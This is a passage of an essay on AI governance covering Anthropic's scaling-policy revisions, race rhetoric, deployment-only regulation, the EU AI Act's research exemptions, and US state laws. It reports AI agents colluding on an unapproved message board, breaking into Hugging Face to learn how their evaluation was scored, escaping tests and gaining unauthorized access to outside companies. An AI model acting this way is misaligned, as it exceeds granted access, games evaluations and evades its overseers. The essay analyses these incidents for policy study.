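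Dependence on AI comes from using it rather than from research, and it mostly creates pressure to keep existing models running. A hospital that relies on this year's model needs it to keep running but doesn't need a more powerful one next year. Barnett's imagined agreement would let existing models run, partly for this reason. Despite this dependence, AI could still be interrupted in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks after a US government order.

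### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies write their own safety rules partly to resist such pressures. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards. The company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Scaling meant making models more capable, so the promise covered research as well as deployment. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

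Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. The second version, in October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. That May it first applied its stricter safeguards to a model. It also decided that month that the security standard need not stop theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not depend much on such theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to pause training if its security fell short, and in an extreme case to delete a model's weights.

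The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to delay a model able to do the work of top research teams, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

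Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it had hoped. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report from the research organization RAND that called the strongest protection against theft "currently not possible".

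In the policy itself, Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

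Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that the old rules distorted the company's judgment of risk. If a finding of danger forces a company to stop for years, the people who assess its models have a strong reason not to find any. A strict promise can therefore make a company worse at detecting harm, even if it makes the company better at acting on the harm it detects.

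Anthropic dropped the promise when it had begun to expect that it might have to keep it. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing or doing something that would slow the company down as much, and he did not think that would be a good idea.

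### Did the commitment hold?

Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

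Some critics saw a pattern, since employees had earlier reassured people that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Mowshowitz concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and that Anthropic's reasoning would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also thought that announcing the change was more honest than quietly breaking the promise later. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

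Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, took a more favorable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they pointed out that the clause about rivals had made all its promises conditional since 2024. They welcomed the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, which also cover some models in internal deployment. But they thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and Williams and Freund feared that some would weaken theirs without offering anything in return. In 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

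The momentum claim predicts that safety standards will relax as spending grows, even without evidence that the risks have fallen. Anthropic had learned a good deal since 2023, mostly about the cost of safeguards, the weakness of its tests and the slowness of governments, but it had not learned that its models were safer. The case is therefore some of the better evidence for institutional pressure in AI. But the pressure Anthropic described came from its rivals' research as much as its own, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if a law held its rivals to the same rule.

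The policy also kept changing after February. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The company replaced some of its old requirements with public goals that do not bind it, and it has met at least one of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. That goal required research the company wanted to do anyway, which made it much easier to keep than a promise to stop.

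### When promises become requirements

In the 1990s the sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into something people feel obliged to deliver. Researchers promise that their technology will be useful, partly to win attention and money. If funders and other researchers accept the promise, they put it on their agendas and divide it into problems that somebody has to solve. A company that ignores the technology then risks falling behind. Even people who doubt the promise may work toward it, because they expect everyone else to.

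The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. He later revised the prediction to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers turned the trend into a shared schedule, with each company planning its next products assuming its rivals would keep up. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could work the same way if other companies plan around it.

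Nobody knows how much difference Moore's prediction made, since customers would have paid for faster chips anyway. Grand promises can also hurt a field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI research had failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, and the government cut most of the field's funding. The objection was to poor performance rather than danger, so the episode shows only that promises can stop attracting support when results disappoint.

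One of the best-documented cases of a promise becoming a requirement inside an AI company concerns safety. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the scaling policy. The work depended on busy people in many departments, some of whom had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. A written goal gave them a reason to cooperate. The effect faded when the company turned to the next level of safeguards, because nobody could see how to meet such daunting goals. Karnofsky helped write the policies he is judging, but he is describing events he saw, and he says he has doubts about whether the work was worth the effort.

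### Talk of races and inevitability

Governments and companies often describe AI as a race, or as something that will arrive whatever anyone does. *Talking AI into Being* (Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, 2022) compared the stories told in the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found them strikingly similar. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and used international competition to support the point. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) examined claims that the United States was racing China to build superintelligence. It argued that the evidence for such a race was weak and that talking about one could help to start it.

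Both studies show what people said or whether it was accurate. Neither measures whether the talk changed anyone's decisions.

Even people who want to slow AI down use this kind of language. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious about negotiating. On this view, calling a pause infeasible makes it harder to achieve one.

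A belief can come true because people act on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the classic example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this could happen at middle levels of risk, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talk that changes those expectations could determine whether the firms race.

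Laboratory experiments support this idea. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. About two-thirds of players cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, compared with about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found a similar effect, but it disappeared when one player could see the other's choice before moving. The name seems to have changed what players expected from each other rather than what they wanted. Choices in a short game differ greatly from decisions about AI, but the result suggests that race talk matters most when companies can't see what their rivals are doing.

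Research begun to win a race can continue after the race is over, as the American atomic bomb project did. Many scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so the case doesn't prove that momentum alone kept the project going.

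For AI, the closest thing to direct evidence is Anthropic's account of why it changed its scaling policy, in which the company named competition as the main reason. But Anthropic had real competitors, so it could have reached the same decision even if nobody had ever used the word "race". A company's public explanation may also leave out other motives.

Jedlička also criticizes recent forecasts in which people gradually lose control to AI. He argues that they include only the feedbacks that make things worse and leave out organized opposition, which technologies have often provoked. The same criticism applies to the momentum claim if its supporters count only the people who want AI to go faster.

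### Insiders who asked for a slowdown

Many of the people closest to AI research asked for restraint in 2026, which suggests that research does not only create supporters. In June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that a company slowing down alone could make things worse if less cautious ones carried on.

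On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their careers and, in many cases, their savings depend on AI, so the letter is the opposite of what Jamieson's account would predict. But signing a request for the means to slow down requires much less sacrifice than quitting or refusing to work on a model.

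Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed him. Amodei says that Anthropic has since brought in outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and that a White House agreement recommended similar steps for the industry. These developments may not have resulted from his call, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which could explain the call, the support for it and the government's interest. The order of events is weak evidence of the effect of public statements, whether they favor caution or deployment.

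### Is it regulatory capture?

Some people see these calls as self-interested. After Amodei outlined possible legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies can pay for lawyers and audits and withstand delays that would ruin a small competitor, so they may welcome rules that look like a burden.

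In the invented example of a company with an eight-month lead, delay hurt the company far less if rivals had to wait too. A leading company therefore has much to gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, whether its leaders fear AI or only want to protect their position. Employees who own shares would gain as well.

But the proposer's motive, whether selfish or sincere, doesn't determine whether a rule is good. A rule may be worth having if it reduces the danger by more than it reduces useful competition. Critics have also attacked Amodei from the other side. Lifland thinks his proposals don't go far enough, because making AI safe would take many years of slower development and therefore an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

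Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than essays. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows human intentions and values). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) instead describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

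Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. No regulator had ordered it, and nine months earlier Anthropic had given up its formal promise to pause. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Their careers did not commit the company to faster development, much as the careers of staff at Fort Detrick did not commit the United States to biological weapons.

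Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the momentum claim, though not yet strong evidence. In the invented example, waiting alone for six weeks would cost $750 million. Anthropic's shares instead rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors either expected the delay to cost little or thought caution was worth the cost. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. But six weeks is short, and outsiders can't tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans or only its schedule, as with OpenAI's two-week halt.

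### Protests and votes against data centers

Opposition has also come from outside the companies. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. One of the speakers had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. A few days before the protest, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Unlike most campaigns against new technologies, these were partly about research rather than deployment.

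Voters were more effective. On November 3, 2026, people in ten American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Voters sided against data centers on nearly all of them, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Companies use data centers both to train models and to run them for customers, so building fewer data centers would slow both research and deployment.

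The votes are good evidence that talk of a race doesn't persuade everyone. A town can still refuse to host AI after hearing that it is inevitable. But opponents mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, and those objections would apply even if every model were perfectly safe. The measures were also local, and people are most likely to hold such a vote where opposition is already strong. A company that loses one can build in another county or country that will accept the project.

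## Is it enough to regulate deployment?

The people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters wanted the law to forbid a kind of research. Many engineers and investors instead favor deployment-only regulation, in which the law governs deployment and leaves research free.

### The case for leaving research alone

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued this way for years. In 2021, while at Facebook, he generally favored "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that he later called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive". According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he also told *Wired* that companies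 using AI will have to follow the strict rules their industries already have, as pharmaceutical companies do.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives the fullest explanation in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he compares an AI model to an electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or car that contains it is an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons instead of motors. Ng argues that a model engineers are still testing in a data center is technology, "essentially a piece of math", and that it becomes an application when somebody builds it into a product with a purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

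*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a similar argument. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it has no special rules for making hammers. Perault adds that rules about model development would leave consumers with fewer choices, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and startups can't.

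Perault mainly wants courts to use existing laws to punish people who misuse AI. Ng also wants safety rules for products and heavier duties for companies whose products reach more people. Ng's approach is stronger, because punishment comes after the harm and the courts won't be able to reach everyone who misuses AI.

One of the four main reasons for the view is that most harm comes from use. A lending program can't discriminate against anyone until a bank uses it, and Ng points out that a chatbot with 100 million users can do far more damage than a research project with 100.

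Research also reveals dangers. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told a US Senate committee that when more people can test AI systems, they find weaknesses that others can then fix. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of what it found in testing.

Rules about research are hard to write and enforce. Lawmakers need something they can measure in advance, and they have usually chosen the amount of computation used in training. Ng thinks this is as poor a guide to danger as horsepower. The measure also goes out of date as training methods improve.

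The last reason is freedom of inquiry. Officials who can forbid research may forbid the wrong research, as NIH did when it suspended work on tuberculosis in the name of preventing pandemics. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LeCun compared the US order that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models to banning the printing press. The order restricted models Anthropic had already released, so LeCun opposes some limits on deployment too.

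These arguments have influenced legislation. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bipartisan bill on the safe development of advanced AI models (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). It would have required developers to adopt a safety plan before training the most expensive models. Ng opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because its requirements didn't depend on whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

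Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the outcome. In a submission to the US government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm describes itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. According to Johnston, a critic of the firm, it also helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections (*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, 2026). LeCun and Ng have interests too, since both have founded AI companies. As with Amodei's proposals, these interests don't settle whether the arguments are right.

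*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z's detailed program, is also less absolute than Perault's title. It accepts that Congress should lead in regulating model development, mainly so that individual states don't. It suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, including evading human control.

### Proposals to stop development itself

Others think that governments should prohibit some AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who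 shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both signed.

A ban on selling superintelligence would not satisfy the statement's signers, because they fear that people could lose control of such a system before anyone decided to sell it. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or how a regulator could know beforehand that a training run would produce a superintelligence.

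The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, filled in many of these details in a draft treaty the following month. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that many by outside estimates. The other main provisions resemble those of the agreement Barnett imagined.

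MIRI's limit is the kind of rule Ng objects to, since it would stop many harmless models along with any dangerous ones. A crude limit is easier to defend if one mistake could be fatal and nobody has a better way to predict which model will be dangerous. But the treaty would also ban research into training methods that could undermine the limit, so it would restrict what scientists may investigate and publish as well as what companies may build.

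The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took a position between these two, asking for the means to slow development but not an immediate ban.

### Momentum and accidents are separate objections

Critics often object that deployment-only regulation comes too late, which can mean two different things.

If only deployment is regulated, then by the time a regulator considers a model, the developer's spending, its customers' expectations and the fear of rivals may have made refusal unlikely. This objection depends on the claim that permitting research creates momentum toward deployment, for which the evidence is mixed.

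If only deployment is regulated, the research may also hurt someone before the rules apply. Even someone who thinks momentum is a myth can make this objection. Gain-of-function research raises the same problem.

The two problems also need different solutions. Suppose a company tests ten models, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident during the tests, and a regulator blocks every dangerous release. The chance of at least one accident is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If better containment cuts the risk to 0.2% per model, the chance falls to about 2%. But containment would not help a weak regulator refuse a profitable, dangerous product.

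### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

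*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's own technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". The model harmed another company even though it had no customers. Ng's definition treats a model under test in a data center as technology, so regulating only deployment would leave it unregulated.

Other developers have had similar accidents, so weak isolation is evidently not just one company's problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI models had escaped another test in May. One of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. But these incidents mostly occurred in hacking tests, so they don't show how often ordinary AI research harms outsiders.

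In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked them to do, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

If better design would have prevented the break-in, that is a reason to require better design, though LeCun may be right that the incident doesn't show that AI is about to slip out of human control. In October, the Korean news site iNews24 reported his claim that developing AI is safer than building jets if suitable safety standards are in place. Aviation regulators step in before an airline sells tickets. In the United States, a company needs permission before it can test-fly a prototype.

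Supporters of the deployment-only view could better reply that the law already covers such accidents. Perault wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws whatever tool someone uses, and a company can be liable for carelessness that harms others even if it has released nothing. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

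Liability has advantages. A court doesn't have to define research, and the fear of a large judgment can make a company more careful beforehand. But a company can compensate the victim of a break-in far more easily than the victims of a catastrophe, which might cost more than the company is worth. Crimes such as hacking usually require intent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Andreessen Horowitz's own roadmap would have judges consider whether a defendant followed its industry's best practices, and somebody has to work out what those are for testing dangerous models.

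The break-in also makes one of Ng's estimates less reassuring. Only to illustrate how to think about the risk of extinction over the next century, Ng put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity below 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other leading systems would fail to stop it below 1 in 100, and the chance that it would gain the ability to succeed below 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. But the second figure depends on AI systems checking one another, and systems with similar training may fail together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they were trying to learn how a test worked, which is very far from wiping out humanity. If the chance that other systems fail to intervene is 50% instead of 1%, the result is 1 in 200,000.

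### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A company that puts a model to work internally may therefore lose the Article 2(8) exemption without selling anything.

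Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Apollo, the safety organization that also published the report by Stix and colleagues, argues that Article 2(8) exempts training and experiments before any deployment. Once a company uses a system or its output in the EU, the Act applies as it would to a product. Article 2(6) then exempts only systems built and used solely for science.

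The Act doesn't define scientific research, but contrasts it with research aimed at products. Apollo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research is small in scale, takes place under controlled conditions and doesn't aim to develop a product. A simulation of how a fruit fly walks would qualify, as would a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but an AI agent that helps build a company's next commercial model would not.

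Apollo admits that the question is still open, partly because the Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places "on the market" and doesn't mention models it puts into service for its own use. Apollo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system in use. But the recital is part of the Act's preamble, which can guide a court but doesn't bind it.

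The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a harder case than ordinary internal use because OpenAI was testing them. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing, except in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had meant its test to stay isolated, so it is unclear whether it counts as real-world testing.

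The European Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This position is easiest to defend for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its development is part of a product's history. The hardest case is a research model that never leaves the company, such as the one with the largest role in the break-in. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

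The Commission is testing its powers anyway. On July 31 its officials said only that developers should have tools to monitor their systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On August 2 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. By mid-October its AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and had formally requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that such requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

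Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its powers to restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its recall do little about a model that nobody sells. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also reply that it has switched off the model and moved to another. Pandit would rather regulators clarify what they can require to prevent the next incident, such as limits on a model's internet access.

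### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, deal with internal use more directly. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. A developer must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" internally. California therefore regulates somewhat more than it did after the veto of SB 1047, though mainly by requiring companies to disclose what they do.

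Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how these laws and the EU's treat internal deployment. The table shows their January 2026 description of each gap in each law.

| Gap | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Internal use probably counts, but the text leaves room for dispute | "Extensively" has no definition | "Extensively" has no definition |
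| Assessments fall behind changing systems | The developer judges whether a change is large enough to reassess | Quarterly summaries, and the developer decides which changes to disclose | Quarterly summaries, and the developer decides which changes to disclose |
| Regulators know too little | A general description of safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents | Summaries without the underlying data, and incident reports within 15 days | Summaries without the underlying data, and incident reports within 72 hours |

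Changing systems are a bigger problem inside a company than outside it. Customers want a product that stays the same for a while, so a developer has reason to release distinct versions. Internally, Kwon and Casper suggest, staff might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day in February while giving it new tools. By March it could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report.

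Regulators may not know which models exist. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and model weights, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but this would not affect a company that did not release its model. New York makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally. California protects employees who report dangers.

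Incident reports help only if companies send them and the law covers the incident. Soares says OpenAI failed to submit a report the EU required after the escape in May. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition could therefore exclude a break-in that injured nobody.

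### Counting internal use or regulating the company

Defining deployment more broadly could repair the deployment-only view while keeping its principle. Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on what a system does, whatever its developer calls it. A model would count as deployed if the company relied on it for important work, if it had access to sensitive infrastructure, or if it ran with reduced safeguards. An agent that writes most of a company's code would then count, even if the code was for research.

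This solves much of the problem of AI that does research, but regulators would depend on companies to report what their systems do. A simpler limit, such as a cap on the total computing power a company has used to run a model, would be easier to check but might not track the danger, since a model can do a great deal of harmless work or a small amount of extremely dangerous work.

A broader definition might also miss the break-in at Hugging Face, because a company doesn't rely on an agent for useful work while only evaluating it. The agents would count as deployed if OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, as developers often do to measure a model's full hacking ability. But if lawmakers broadened the definition to include tests, they would be starting to regulate research.

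The alternative is entity-based regulation, which places duties on the developer as an organization. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Regulators would supervise a company once it spent enough on AI research and development, and would cover how it managed risks throughout its work. Governments already supervise banks this way, in addition to regulating individual loans. The laws in California and New York are partly entity-based, since they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

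If regulators supervise the company, they don't have to decide whether a particular session with an AI agent was research or deployment. This also answers Perault's worry about startups, because most of them would be too small to be supervised. Ng might object to it less than to other rules on development, since in his statement he approves of stricter workplace safety requirements for large employers than for small ones.

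But a threshold based on size can miss dangerous work. If the cost of training a dangerous model keeps falling, a small company will eventually be able to afford one. A large company might also move risky work to a contractor. And supervisors would need to see inside the company, which means access to valuable trade secrets. Kwon and Casper note that other industries have managed this. US nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants, and drug companies must show regulators their plans for a trial before it starts.

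### How much of the deployment-only view survives?

Ng and Perault are right about most of the harm AI does now. Rules for lending, medical devices and fraud should apply to the people who lend, treat patients and commit fraud, and the size of the model they used hardly matters. Few of these problems require control over AI research.

The argument that research reveals dangers also holds up, and the break-in even supports it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability because it needed to know how dangerous they were. A law that banned such tests could lead companies to release models without knowing how dangerous they are. Requiring companies to isolate the tests properly would reduce the risk while still letting them learn most of what the tests can show.

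A deployment-only law also has to define research, so the difficulty of defining it is a weaker argument for such a law than it appears. The law must specify where research ends and regulation begins, and the disputes over Article 2(8) and the word "extensively" show how hard that is. Entity-based rules largely avoid the problem.

Freedom of inquiry is a strong argument against telling scientists which ideas they may study, but a much weaker one against telling a company how to run a dangerous experiment. A chemist can be free to study a toxic gas without being free to let it leak into nearby houses. MIRI's treaty does restrict ideas, so its supporters need a stronger justification than the break-in provides. They would have to show that containment will fail for more capable models, or that governments won't be able to refuse deployment once such models exist.

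Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that Europe should discourage irresponsible companies with clear rules and heavy fines instead of banning research. This would deal with accidents, but it doesn't answer the momentum objection. If research makes a dangerous model too valuable to refuse, safe laboratories will not help unless somebody can still prevent its use.

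## Can research be allowed while deployment stays a separate decision?

A middle position between banning research and regulating only deployment is to let scientists investigate a dangerous technology but require a separate body's approval at each stage gate. Callies proposed this for solar geoengineering, and the British SPICE project had already tried a version of it.

### The SPICE stage gate

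SPICE planned to spray water from a tethered balloon. According to Stilgoe's *Experiment Earth*, the test would have released no more water than it takes to fill a child's paddling pool. Two university ethics committees approved it, one because it involved no animals or human subjects. But the journalists and campaigners who followed the project were "less concerned about the experiment going wrong than about it going right", and neither committee's approval addressed that worry.

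The project's main public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, therefore added a stage gate. Before the balloon could fly, the researchers had to show that they had:

- identified the risks of the test and kept them acceptable;
- complied with the relevant regulations;
- planned how to explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
- described the possible uses and effects of the technology, and arranged to keep them under review;
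- found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

An independent panel, which included natural and social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group, met in June 2011. The panel was satisfied on risk and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria, so the council postponed the test. The researchers cancelled it the next year after the dispute over the patent, so the gate never led to a final decision.

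The panel delayed a physically harmless experiment because of questions about what it might lead to, the kind of scrutiny Lin had found missing elsewhere. But none of the panel's criteria covered conflicts of interest, and the patent came to light separately. The team also had to describe possible uses of the technology, but not to show that anyone could refuse them later. Stopping was fairly easy, because the balloon was only one part of SPICE and the laboratory and modeling work continued without it.

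### Who could stop a larger program?

ARIA, the British agency now funding research on cooling the climate, has stricter conditions for outdoor tests. It bans toxic materials and lasting effects, and it requires researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people beforehand. These conditions make each experiment safer, but they don't determine what a government does with the results.

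ARIA acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology. In one of the negotiation studies it funded, 35 people played governments and other actors in three two-day simulations, and each time they failed to agree on a framework for governing stratospheric particles. The players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments. Requiring a separate decision before deployment does little if each country can decide for itself where research ends.

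McKinnon wants governance that can detect lock-in and slow or stop a whole program, as well as approve or refuse single experiments. An oversight body would watch continuously for signs of lock-in. If it found any, funders could withhold money or institutions could refuse ethical approval. For a program much further along, governments could ban large field experiments by treaty, as they have banned nuclear tests. McKinnon would not exempt any research in advance, even computer modeling or laboratory work, because early steps do the most to determine what gets locked in.

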